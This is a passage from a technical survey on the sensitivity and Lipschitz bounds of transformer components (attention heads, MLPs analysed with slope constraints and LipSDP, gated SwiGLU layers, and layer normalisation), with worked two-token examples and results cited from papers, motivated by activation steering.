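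dfᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ εⱼ + Cᵢ G εᵢ + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − fᵢ)(εⱼᵀ G xᵢ)

with Cᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ (xⱼ − fᵢ)(xⱼ − fᵢ)ᵀ. In the middle term, token i changes what it looks for. In the last term, the tokens change how well they match what token i looks for. In a left-to-right model the sums stop at j = i, and the formula is otherwise the same.

Kim and colleagues derived this Jacobian and pointed out that Cᵢ is a covariance matrix. It measures the spread of the tokens, weighted by the attention token i gives them. If token i attends only to tokens that are nearly alike, Cᵢ is close to zero, because shifting attention between nearly equal vectors barely changes their average. When all tokens are identical, as in the clustered states of the previous section, only the first sum remains, and its Jacobian has norm 1 if Wⱽ is the identity. If token i divides its attention between vectors that are far apart, Cᵢ grows with the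 square of the distance between them.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature. Moving the scores by a vector of length 1 therefore moves the weights by at most 1/2.

Attention lacks this guarantee because it uses the token vectors twice, first to compute the scores that go into the softmax and then in the sum weighted by the softmax's output. Moving xᵢ by ε changes the score of token j by up to ‖G‖·‖xⱼ‖·‖ε‖, and the resulting change in weight multiplies xⱼ again. The slope of the softmax is bounded, but the product also contains ‖xⱼ‖ twice, and ‖xⱼ‖ can be arbitrarily large.

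Kim and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a head's weight matrices are nonzero, no finite constant bounds its sensitivity over all inputs, in the Euclidean norm or any other p-norm. The proof sets xᵢ = 0, which makes all scores in row i zero and all attention weights in that row 1/n, wherever the other tokens lie. The block of the Jacobian that links fᵢ to xᵢ becomes I/n + CᵢG, where Cᵢ is now the ordinary covariance of the tokens. Spreading the other tokens further apart can make this block arbitrarily large. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not generally restore a bound, since one can usually choose an xᵢ that cancels the query bias.

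Two tokens with one entry each are enough to see the effect. Set all weights to 1. Token 1 gives itself the score x₁² and gives token 2 the score x₁x₂, so

f₁ = p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂, with p = sigmoid(x₁(x₁ − x₂))

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). In a left-to-right model, x₁ would be the later token. Differentiating gives

∂f₁/∂x₁ = p + p(1 − p)(2x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₂)

which at x₁ = 0 equals 1/2 + x₂²/4. The 1/2 comes from mixing with fixed weights, and the rest comes from the change in the weights.

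| x₁ | x₂ | Output f₁ | Slope ∂f₁/∂x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 25.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 7.32 | 19.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.92 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.999 | 0.009 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2500.5 |

A linear model x(k+1) = Ax(k) has one fixed entry for this slope. If an engineer sets it to 25.5, the correct value at (0, 10), the model predicts that moving x₁ to 0.5 raises the output from 5 to 17.75. The true output is 9.92, and it cannot exceed 10 because it is an average of 0.5 and 10. An eigenvalue test on the head's Jacobian would also show strong amplification at (0, 10) but none at (1, 10), although the inputs differ by only one unit in one token.

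Engineers often model a varying system as one fixed matrix A plus an error of bounded size. This fails here if the inputs are unbounded, because for any A and any error bound, some x₂ produces a slope that differs from A by more than the bound. A linear model of attention therefore needs a stated region of inputs and an error bound that holds throughout that region.

However, the slope is steep only over a short range. With x₂ = 10, attention switches almost entirely from one token to the other as x₁ moves from −0.5 to 0.5, and the output always stays between x₁ and x₂. The slope of 25.5 is a realistic estimate of the effect of a small steering vector, but it greatly overstates the effect of a change of size 1 in x₁, which moves the output by only 5.

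### Bounds on a ball of inputs

If every token vector has length at most R, the attention head has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that constant can still be very large. The inputs that Kim and colleagues use in their proof show that it grows at least in proportion to R².

*How Smooth Is Attention?* gives an upper bound for n tokens in this ball:

Lip ≤ √3 · ‖Wⱽ‖ · √(‖G‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n)

For left-to-right attention, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1. Both versions grow like R²√n when ‖G‖R² is large. A bound by Hu and colleagues, included in the survey by Luo and colleagues, contains the factor n(n + 1). For 100 tokens, that factor is 10,100, while √n is 10.

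The factor √n arises when all n tokens attend almost entirely to one of them. If that token moves by ε, each of the n outputs moves by about ε, so the table of outputs moves by about √n·ε in Euclidean length. No bound of this kind can avoid the factor at realistic text lengths. *How Smooth Is Attention?* also proves that when Wⱽ is the identity, the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 as long as n is below a limit that grows exponentially with R². For BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, that limit is far above any text length in use.

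A second bound in the same work does not depend on n, but it contains the factor e^(2‖G‖R²). With ‖G‖ = ‖Wⱽ‖ = 1 and R = 3, the bound is about 1.8 billion, so it is useful only for extremely long texts.

The dependence on R² is less typical than the dependence on √n. In almost every arrangement of tokens, each token gives its highest score to a single token, and scaling up the arrangement drives the weight on that highest-scoring token to 1 exponentially fast. The covariance then vanishes faster than R² grows, and the sensitivity approaches a limit of at most ‖Wⱽ‖√n. In the two-token example, scaling (1, 10) to (10, 100) makes the slope practically zero. Scaling (0, 10) to (0, 100) raises it to 2500.5, because the two scores stay tied. Exact ties have probability zero, but near-ties also occur at any finite R, and a trained head that divides its attention between two tokens has a near-tie.

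*How Smooth Is Attention?* also measured sensitivity on text. It computed the norm of the Jacobian of single attention layers, each with 12 heads, for passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In two versions of BERT and a randomly initialized GPT-2, the norm grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens. At that rate, making the text four times as long would raise the sensitivity by about 40%, whereas growth like √n would double it. The faster rate appeared on artificial inputs in which one token vector was separated from a cluster of all the others. In the BERT models, these artificial vectors had about the same magnitude as real ones. The random GPT-2 reached the faster rate only with vectors of magnitude 100, while real ones averaged 27.7.

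Pretrained GPT-2 did not fit this pattern, and its sensitivity sometimes grew faster than √n. Longer passages apparently also produced longer token vectors at the input to attention, so R increased with n. This does not contradict the bound, which holds R fixed, but a constant measured on short prompts may be too low for long ones.

Nobody has shown that any actual text produces the artificial inputs. This is less reassuring for activation steering than for ordinary use, because an operator adds vectors directly to the activations and can reach states that no prompt produces. Normalisation still limits R during steering, but not to a small value. The average length of the token vectors in these experiments ranged from 15.5 to 27.7, so R² was between about 240 and 770.

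### Bounds that use the attention weights

A bound for the whole ball has to cover the worst division of attention, even if the head at hand is nowhere near it. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (July 2025) therefore keeps the actual weights in the formula:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖Wⱽ‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖G‖ · maxᵢ ‖diag(Pᵢ) − PᵢᵀPᵢ‖)

Here X is the table of inputs and Pᵢ is row i of the attention table, written as a row vector. The two terms in the parentheses correspond to the two parts of the derivative. The last factor, the norm of the softmax Jacobian for row i, is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row. An even split between two tokens gives the maximum of 1/2. Uniform attention over 100 tokens gives 0.01, and weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give about 0.02. By this measure, the head is least sensitive when it attends to one token or spreads its attention over very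 many.

In the two-token example at (0, 10), the true norm is about 25.5. This bound is about 101, while the bound for the ball with R = 10 is about 520. At (1, 10), this bound falls to 1.5, close to the true norm of 1.4.

The bound can grow linearly with n, which is worse in theory than √n. On real images, the small softmax factor more than compensated for this. In ViT-L, an image transformer, the bound was lower than all earlier ones in every head and layer across 5,000 images of 196 tokens each. This advantage may not carry over to text generation, where the second token can attend only to itself and the first. If it splits its attention evenly between them, the softmax factor reaches its maximum of 1/2 for the whole table.

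The same work then tested whether penalising large values of the softmax factor during training makes a model more robust. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, accuracy under one common attack rose from 13.1% to 18.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. A milder penalty kept ordinary accuracy at 91.1% and reached 15.5% under attack. The bound is therefore linked to actual behaviour, but only modestly, since most attacks still succeeded.

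Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, replaces the estimate for softmax with an exact value, using a different measure of change. Suppose each score may move by at most δ. For small δ, the sum of the absolute changes in the weights is then at most θδ, where

θ = 4 · max over groups S of p(S)(1 − p(S))

and p(S) is the total weight on the tokens in S. The worst case raises the scores in one group and lowers all the others, so θ reaches 1 whenever some group holds exactly half of the weight. Weights of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1 allow such a split. If one token holds 0.9, the best split is 0.9 against 0.1, and θ is 0.36.

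Uniform attention over 100 tokens has θ = 1, the highest possible value, but a Euclidean norm of only 0.01. The two values are consistent because they measure changes differently. If 50 scores rise by a small amount δ and the other 50 fall by δ, the score change has a Euclidean length of 10δ, even though each score moves by only δ. Each weight then changes by 0.01δ, so the weight changes add up to δ but have a Euclidean length of only 0.1δ. The Euclidean norm is the ratio of the two lengths, 0.1δ/10δ = 0.01, while θ compares the total weight change, δ, with the change in each score, also δ.

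Emadi goes on to bound a whole head by measuring a change to the inputs or outputs by the token that moves furthest. For one head, before the output matrix, the bound is

‖Wⱽ‖ · (1 + 2θB²‖W^Q‖‖W^K‖/√d)

where B is the length of the longest token vector, W^Q and W^K are the query and key matrices, d is the head's width and θ is the largest value in any row. Text length does not appear. If all tokens attend to one token and that token moves by ε, no single output moves by more than about ε, however many there are. Converting the result back to Euclidean length can cost the factor √n again. The length-free bound is the better tool for someone who steers and reads out a single token, and the Euclidean one for someone who cares about the total change across a text.

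Emadi trained three language models of 774 million parameters for 2,000 updates each and sampled attention rows from the first, middle and last layers to see which values of θ occur. θ is hard to compute exactly for long rows, so the measurements are lower bounds. Attention became much more concentrated during training, with the average largest weight in a row rising from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median lower bound on θ stayed at or above 0.995 in every sampled layer. Knowing the attention weights therefore hardly improves the sensitivity bound for a typical row. In the middle layer, the lowest 5% of rows had values at or below a cutoff between 0.26 and 0.58, and their largest weights approached 0.9. The runs covered only the beginning of training, and Emadi measured only the softmax factor, so the results do not establish how sensitive complete heads are in a finished model. The paper's current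 version also drops an earlier claim about how sensitivity scales with depth, after reviewers found an error in the derivation.

A bound that uses the attention weights at one input may not hold once an intervention moves the input a finite distance. The inputs (0, 10) and (1, 10) are one unit apart, but the July 2025 bound is 101 at the first and 1.5 at the second. A guarantee for a steering vector of length 1 has to cover every state between the start and the end, where the attention weights are not known in advance. Emadi therefore sets θ to 1 in the version that covers a whole region, which removes the refinement.

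### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues also changed the scoring rule so that a global constant exists. Their *L2 attention* scores two tokens by the distance between their query and key vectors instead of by a dot product:

sᵢⱼ = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d

Expanding −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² gives 2qᵢ·kⱼ − ‖qᵢ‖² − ‖kⱼ‖². The term ‖qᵢ‖² is the same for all j and cancels in the softmax, so L2 attention is dot-product attention with the dot product doubled and a penalty on keys with large norms. A token's weight falls exponentially fast with distance, while its contribution to the covariance before weighting grows only with the square of the distance, so the covariance stays bounded.

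In the two-token example with all weights 1, token 1's score is 0 for itself and −(x₁ − x₂)² for token 2. The slope at (0, 10) is practically 1 instead of 25.5, and it does not exceed about 1.3 for any pair of inputs.

The guarantee requires each head's query and key matrices to be equal. If they differ, one can place the other tokens at equal, large distances from token i's query. The attention weights are then uniform however far out the tokens lie, and the sensitivity is again unlimited. For heads with equal matrices and one further fixed multiplication, Kim and colleagues prove a bound that grows like log n when changes are measured by their largest entry, and like √n·log n when they are measured by Euclidean length. Both bounds also depend on the norms of the weight matrices.

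With equal matrices, however, a head can never attend more to another token than to the current one, because each token is at distance zero from itself and so its score with itself is always the highest. A dot-product head can easily attend more to another token, for instance to copy a word from earlier in the text.

Kim and colleagues tested for a drop in performance on Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, with models that predict one character at a time. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) at a fixed learning rate.

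| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | 10 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.061 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 1.017 at 8 layers |
| L2, equal matrices | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.019 | 1.008 at 12 layers |
| L2, scaled to be a contraction | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.072 | 1.029 at 16 layers |

Dot-product models failed to train beyond 10 layers in this setting, while both kinds of L2 model trained with 18, the most that fit on the hardware. The models in the last row divide each attention output by its proven bound. They need about twice as many layers to come close to the others, and with five layers an epoch of training took 127 seconds instead of 110. This scaling does not make the complete residual step a contraction, because if attention stretches differences by at most c < 1, x + f(x) can still stretch them by up to 1 + c.

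The loss in quality was small, but these were tiny models on one dataset, and the restriction on copying may reduce quality more in a large model. L2 attention also doesn't help with steering an existing model. The model's weights were trained to work with dot-product scores, and switching to L2 attention afterwards would change its behaviour, so the developer has to choose L2 attention before training.

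### What freezing the other tokens leaves out

An analysis that follows only the last token sets εⱼ = 0 for every other token in the formula for dfᵢ. This leaves Pᵢᵢεᵢ, the covariance term, and one part of the last sum.

Suppose instead that the operator steers every position, as in Contrastive Activation Addition, and that each token entering the head moves by the same small vector v. The weights sum to one, so the first sum becomes v instead of Pᵢᵢv. The last sum disappears, because the weighted deviations xⱼ − fᵢ add up to zero. The full derivative is then

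dfᵢ = v + CᵢGv

If the last token gives itself a weight of 0.05, an analysis that freezes the other tokens counts only 5% of the vector that attention passes on. In a real block, normalisation comes first and changes v differently for each token, so the cancellation in the last sum is only approximate.

In the two-token example, the size of the error from freezing token 2 depends on the state. At (0, 10) the error is small: the slope is 25.5 with token 2 frozen and 26 when both tokens move. At (1, 10) the frozen slope is 0.009 and the true slope is 1.01. Someone who looked only at the frozen slope would conclude that this head removes the steering vector, but the head passes it on almost unchanged.

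*Intrinsic Structure* treats the whole attention output as an outside input, which also removes the covariance term. That term accounts for 25 of the 25.5 at (0, 10).

During generation, steering only the last position also affects later tokens through attention. Once the model has produced a token, the steered position becomes an earlier one, and the model caches its altered keys and values, which every new token attends to. After 50 steered tokens, the last token of the next pass attends to 50 altered positions. An analysis that holds those positions fixed when computing the Jacobian omits every effect that reaches the token through them.

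## The MLP, bounded slopes and quadratic constraints

The simplest MLP has only one kind of nonlinearity, a fixed scalar function applied to each hidden unit separately. Control engineers already deal with such functions in valves and motors that saturate. They replace the exact function with limits on its slope, then prove stability for every function within those limits. This works better for the MLP than for any other part of the transformer block.

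### Slope restriction

A function φ is *slope-restricted* on [α, β] if the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between α and β. ReLU is slope-restricted on [0, 1]. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, and its slope ranges from about −0.13 to 1.13.

Let Δx be the difference between two inputs and Δw the difference between the two outputs. Since Δw lies between αΔx and βΔx,

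(Δw − αΔx)(βΔx − Δw) ≥ 0

For ReLU, this inequality is Δw(Δx − Δw) ≥ 0. For example, between the inputs −1 and 2, Δx is 3, Δw is 2 and the left side is 2. The inequality is quadratic in the differences, like the Lyapunov function xᵀPx, so one can add the two in a proof.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues require α ≥ 0 in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and claim that all activation functions in deep learning meet this condition, but GELU does not. *ECLipsE* (2024) drops the requirement, and the inequality remains valid without it. Alternatively, one can write GELU(x) as −0.13x + 1.26ψ(x), where ψ has slopes between 0 and 1, and treat −0.13x as part of the surrounding linear system.

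### Lur'e systems

A *Lur'e system* is a linear system in feedback with such a function:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B w(k), with w(k) = φ(C x(k))

An MLP with its residual connection has this form if we leave out normalisation and treat the attention output as an external input. A is the identity, C is the first weight matrix and B is the second.

To prove that a Lur'e system contracts, take two trajectories and let Δx and Δw be the differences between their states and between their values of w. With V(Δx) = ΔxᵀPΔx, one looks for a positive definite P and a number λ ≥ 0 such that

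V(AΔx + BΔw) − ρ²V(Δx) + λ(Δw − αCΔx)(βCΔx − Δw) ≤ 0

for all Δx and Δw, including pairs that φ never produces. For pairs that φ does produce, the last term is at least zero, so the first two must add up to zero or less. The distance √V therefore shrinks to at most ρ times its previous value at each step. When φ acts on several units, each unit has its own inequality and its own λ. For a fixed ρ, the unknowns P and λ enter linearly, which makes the search a *semidefinite program*: an optimisation problem with the constraint that some matrix, linear in the unknowns, has no positive eigenvalue. Standard software solves such problems reliably if they are not too large.

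For the system x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.2 ReLU(x(k)), with P = 1, ρ = 0.7 and λ = 1.68, the left side of the condition equals −0.24(Δx − Δw)², which is never positive. The distance between two trajectories therefore shrinks to at most 70% of its previous value at each step. No smaller factor is possible, because the system multiplies positive states by −0.7. The cruder *small-gain* method uses only the bound |Δw| ≤ |Δx|. Its factor is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, which does not prove that distances shrink, because the method does not account for the opposite signs of the two terms.

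Some components, such as a time delay, have memory and satisfy no useful inequality at a single step. An *integral quadratic constraint* instead requires a quadratic expression in the component's inputs and outputs to be non-negative when summed over time. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) combines such constraints with slope constraints for every layer of a neural network that controls a linear system. If the resulting matrix inequality has a solution, any two trajectories approach each other when there is no external input, and differences between external inputs have a bounded effect. The paper compares trajectories with each other rather than with an equilibrium because the network's bias terms can move or remove the equilibrium.

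In that setting, the same network runs at every time step. A transformer's blocks differ from one another, so one has to check contraction for each block.

### Contraction and the residual connection

The residual connection prevents a proof of contraction even in one dimension. Consider

x⁺ = x + bφ(cx)

For any two states, Δx⁺ = (1 + bcs)Δx, where s is a slope between α and β. If s can be 0, the multiplier can equal 1 whatever b and c are, so no factor ρ < 1 holds for every allowed slope. The same is true in higher dimensions. A certificate based on slopes between 0 and 1 has to allow for all slopes being 0, in which case the block's Jacobian is the identity, which preserves length for every choice of P. This can happen with ReLU when all hidden units are off, because the MLP's output is then locally constant and the block moves all nearby states by the same vector.

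If slopes lie between 0 and 1, we can still prove that distances never grow when −2 ≤ bc ≤ 0, because the multiplier then stays between −1 and 1. Even this guarantee fails for GELU. When bc = −1, GELU's slope of −0.13 gives a multiplier of 1.13, and when bc is positive, its slope of 1.13 gives a multiplier above 1. A leaky ReLU with a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs does contract when bc = −1, because its multiplier lies between 0 and 0.9.

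Designers can also weaken the residual connection by using (1 − a)x + aF(x), with a between 0 and 1. *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2021) proves that this map contracts for small enough a if F is Lipschitz and has a one-sided Lipschitz constant below 1. The one-sided constant limits only how strongly F pushes two states apart. For example, F(x) = −3 ReLU(x) has Lipschitz constant 3 but one-sided constant 0, and with a = 0.25 each step multiplies the difference between two states by a factor between 0 and 0.75. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (Pethick, 2026) proposes the same kind of weighted sum for models that repeat a block. Someone steering an existing language model can't make this change without altering the model.

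### LipSDP

A bound on the gain is still useful when contraction fails. Fazlyab and colleagues compute one with a method called *LipSDP*. For a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W¹φ(W⁰x + b⁰) + b¹

let Δz = W⁰Δx be the difference between the inputs to the hidden units and Δw the difference between their outputs. LipSDP looks for the smallest L², with multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0, such that

‖W¹Δw‖² − L²‖Δx‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ(Δwᵢ − αΔzᵢ)(βΔzᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≤ 0

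for all Δx and Δw. The sum is non-negative for the real network, so ‖W¹Δw‖, the change in the output, is at most L‖Δx‖. For a plain MLP without normalisation, this means that adding a vector v to its input moves its output by at most L‖v‖, whatever the prompt.

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Multiplying the norms of its two weight matrices gives a bound of √2 · √2 = 2. With L = 1 and both multipliers equal to 2, the left side of the LipSDP condition is −(Δx − Δw₁ − Δw₂)², which is never positive, so LipSDP proves the exact value. Its bound is tighter because it accounts for the minus sign in front of the second unit, which doesn't affect the product of norms.

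LipSDP can also overestimate the Lipschitz constant. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but LipSDP gives 2. The method allows both units to have slope 1 at the same time, although one of them is always off. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of numbers. When MaxMin is rewritten with ReLUs, LipSDP fails to find its true constant of 1, so the paper derives separate constraints for it.

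Fazlyab and colleagues originally offered a variant, meant to be more accurate, that also linked pairs of hidden units. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this variant is wrong. They built a network with two hidden units that closely follows a cosine curve and therefore has a Lipschitz constant of about 1, yet the variant gave arbitrarily small bounds on that constant. The linked constraint assumes that if one unit's input rises more than another's, its output rises at least as much as the other's. This is false for ReLU, because raising one unit's input from −1.5 to 0 leaves its output at 0, while raising another's from 0 to 1 raises its output by 1. The error does not affect the version above, which uses one multiplier per unit.

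### How the computation scales

LipSDP's running time rises steeply with the number of hidden units. On a nine-core computer, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 28 seconds for one hidden layer of 1,000 units and 735 seconds for one of 3,000, so the time grew roughly with the cube of the width. Their largest network, with 500 layers of 100 units each, took about 12 minutes. For that network, they split the layers into groups of five and multiplied the groups' bounds, which loses some accuracy.

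Later methods mostly aim to handle deeper networks. *ECLipsE* solves one small semidefinite program per layer and passes a matrix on to the next. Wang and colleagues' review reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, while its memory use does not grow with depth and its running time grows only linearly. A faster version replaces each program with a formula but gives looser bounds. EP-LipSDP reaches the same optimum as LipSDP with less memory. For a network inside a control loop, Wang and colleagues reduce the final matrix inequality to a size that depends on the linear system, its uncertain parts and the last two layers of the network, regardless of the network's depth.

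*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) shows that splitting a network into a fully independent program for each layer removes the benefit, because the result is exactly the product of the matrix norms. Each program still takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width. The paper reduces this time with random projections, but the bound then holds only with high probability.

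For a transformer, progress on width matters much more than progress on depth, because each MLP has just one hidden layer and attention separates it from the next. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 hidden units in each of its 48 MLPs. At the cubic rate that Fazlyab and colleagues observed, LipSDP would need about two hours for each MLP, if memory sufficed, and current models are much wider. In experiments on random networks, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) found that the computation required by several LipSDP-type methods grew quickly with width. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) likewise concludes that such methods still scale far worse than the product of norms. A bound for a whole transformer must also combine the MLPs with everything between them, usually by multiplying bounds across layers.

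### Gated MLPs

Many recent language models use a gated MLP called SwiGLU instead of the plain one:

f(x) = W₃[SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ W₂x]

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is a smooth function much like GELU. SiLU is slope-restricted, with slopes between about −0.1 and 1.1, but the product is not. For large positive t, SiLU(t) is almost equal to t, so each hidden unit approximately multiplies two linear functions of x. If all weights are 1 and x is a single number, the output is about 100 at x = 10 and 10,000 at x = 100. The slope rises from about 20 to 200 and keeps growing with x, so no finite β bounds it for every input.

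The Jacobian, which *Spike No More* (2023) derives for this layer, has the same problem in any number of dimensions:

J = W₃[diag(W₂x) diag(SiLU′(W₁x)) W₁ + diag(SiLU(W₁x)) W₂]

Both terms contain a factor that can grow in proportion to x. *Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) excludes SwiGLU from its Lipschitz assumption for this reason. This leaves a large gap in coverage because, according to Pethick, the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold 44% of the parameters outside the embeddings in a standard text-generating transformer.

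Normalising the input restores a bound. Pethick proves that if a suitable normalisation layer precedes SwiGLU, then

Lip ≤ √d · ω · ‖W₃‖ · (1.1 r₂‖W₁‖ + r₁‖W₂‖)

where d is the width of the input, r₁ and r₂ are the lengths of the longest rows of W₁ and W₂, and ω is a scale set by the normalisation. The row lengths appear because they limit how large any single hidden unit can become, and each unit's size multiplies the other factor's sensitivity. For d = 4,096, ω = 1/2, matrix norms of 1 and longest rows of 0.5, the bound is about 34. None of the three matrices stretches any vector, yet the proof still allows the MLP to enlarge a difference 34 times. Pethick's normalisation also includes a large constant in its denominator, so that it never stretches differences itself. Ordinary models use a much smaller constant, which makes the bound worse.

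Pethick uses the formula mainly to decide which weights to limit during training. At 70% accuracy on an artificial classification task with 64-dimensional inputs, limiting both row lengths and matrix norms gave certified safe distances 1.2 times as large as limiting matrix norms alone. The gain is modest, and the tested network was a single SwiGLU block.

Another remedy is to normalise only the input of the gate. *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026) finds that the output then grows linearly instead of quadratically, because one of the two factors stays bounded. Either way, each hidden unit still depends on two numbers rather than one, so the slope inequality in LipSDP does not apply to the gated unit as a whole.

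### Softmax and attention

Softmax does satisfy a quadratic constraint. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that it is the gradient of a convex function, the logarithm of Σ exp(sⱼ), and that such gradients obey a version of the slope inequality. Let Δs be the change in a row of scores and Δp the change in the attention weights. Their constraint uses β = 1, but the Lipschitz constant of 1/2 that Luo and colleagues proved for softmax allows the tighter form

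Δpᵀ(½Δs − Δp) ≥ 0

*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) also measured softmax on attention scores from GPT-2 and Qwen3 and never found a sensitivity above 1/2. Unlike the MLP constraint, the softmax constraint holds only for a row of scores as a whole, because a token can lose weight while its score rises if other scores rise more.

This constraint is enough to bound the Lipschitz constant of a simplified attention head in which the last token attends only to earlier tokens, and these stay fixed. The scores are then linear in the last token's vector x, and the output is linear in the attention weights, so the head has the structure of a one-hidden-layer MLP with softmax as its activation function. Its Lipschitz constant is at most ½‖X‖²‖G‖, where X is the table of earlier tokens and G is the matrix that produces the scores. With one-dimensional tokens at 10 and −10 and G = 1, the output is 10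 tanh(10x), whose steepest slope of 100 equals the bound.

A real attention head doesn't have this structure, because the last token also attends to itself, so its vector x enters both the scores and the average. Steering every position makes the earlier tokens vary in the same way. Over unbounded inputs, the resulting products have no slope limit, and neither does SwiGLU. The products can be bounded if the inputs stay within a known region. *Conic relaxations*, such as those in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026), are among the methods for certified worst-case bounds.

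## Layer normalisation, bounded inputs and lost scale

Attention and gated MLPs have a finite maximum slope only when their inputs are bounded. Normalisation bounds these inputs by rescaling every token's vector before each sub-layer. This rescaling discards the vector's length, so the effect of a steering vector depends on the length of the activation it is added to.

### The normalisation Jacobian

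For a vector x with d entries, LayerNorm computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β, with σ = √(Var(x) + ε)

Here μ is the mean of the entries and Var(x) is their variance. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁵. The original 2016 definition had ε = 0, but *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) notes that implementations add a nonzero ε for numerical stability. RMSNorm leaves out μ and β and uses the mean of the squared entries instead of the variance.

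To find the Jacobian, write z = x − μ for the centred vector, so that σ² = ‖z‖²/d + ε. If z changes by a small δz, then σ changes by zᵀδz/(dσ), and the quotient rule gives

δ(z/σ) = δz/σ − z(zᵀδz)/(dσ³)

In matrix form, with **1** for the vector of ones, the Jacobian is

J = (1/σ) · diag(γ) · (I − **11**ᵀ/d − zzᵀ/(dσ²))

The term **11**ᵀ/d removes any change that is the same in every entry. The last term removes the change along z, the radial direction, because lengthening z does not change its direction. The rest of the change is divided by σ and multiplied by the gains. For RMSNorm, the term **11**ᵀ/d is absent and z is x. The radial change is removed completely only if ε = 0. Otherwise, as Emadi shows, a fraction ε/σ² of it remains, which is less than a millionth when σ is about 3.6.

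With unit gain and ε = 0, RMSNorm divides the vector (3, 4) by its root mean square, about 3.54. Moving the input by 0.1 along its own direction, (0.6, 0.8), leaves the output unchanged, while moving it by 0.1 in the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), changes the output by 0.028. At (30, 40), the same perpendicular move changes the output by only 0.0028.

LayerNorm is completely insensitive to one direction, that of a vector with the same number in every entry. Models such as GPT-2 apply a final LayerNorm after the last block, so every component reads the stream through a LayerNorm. Adding a steering vector in this direction therefore has no effect on the next-token scores, whatever its magnitude, although it does under RMSNorm.

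### What the sub-layers receive

With unit gain and no bias, a normalised vector has length at most √d, which is 27.7 for GPT-2 small (d = 768) and 64 for a model with d = 4,096. For learned gains γ and biases β, Emadi gives the limit √d · (max|γᵢ| + max|βᵢ|). The first limit explains the average length of 27.7 that *How Smooth Is Attention?* measured in a randomly initialised GPT-2, because training had not yet changed the gains.

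This limit keeps the local bounds for attention and gated MLPs finite for every prompt, but they can still be large. For example, if a head of width 64 reads vectors of norm 27.7 and its weight matrices all have norm 1, Emadi's length-free bound allows the head to enlarge a change in its input by a factor of up to 193.

It also matters whether a guarantee applies to perturbations before or after normalisation. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, for example, tests its bounds by perturbing the normalised tokens. Normalisation multiplies a small zero-mean change in the residual stream, perpendicular to the centred activation z, by √d/‖z‖ before it reaches the head. For d = 768, this factor is 0.28 if z has length 100 and 1.39 if it has length 20. The same certified radius therefore covers a much larger intervention on the longer activation.

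### Nearly constant vectors and the role of ε

Dividing by σ makes the Jacobian large when the entries of x are almost equal. Its operator norm is at most max|γᵢ|/σ, which is at most max|γᵢ|/√ε because σ is never below √ε. For unit gain and ε = 10⁻⁵, the latter bound is about 316.

When the input has two entries, let δ be half the difference between them. LayerNorm's first output is δ/√(δ² + ε), and its second is the negative of the first.

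| Input | First output with ε = 10⁻⁵ | First output with ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 0 | undefined |
| (5.001, 5) | 0.16 | 1 |
| (5.01, 5) | 0.85 | 1 |
| (5.1, 5) | 0.998 | 1 |
| (6, 5) | 1.000 | 1 |

Without ε, the output jumps from −1 to 1 as the first entry passes the second, so no finite Lipschitz constant exists. Adding ε replaces the jump with a steep but continuous change.

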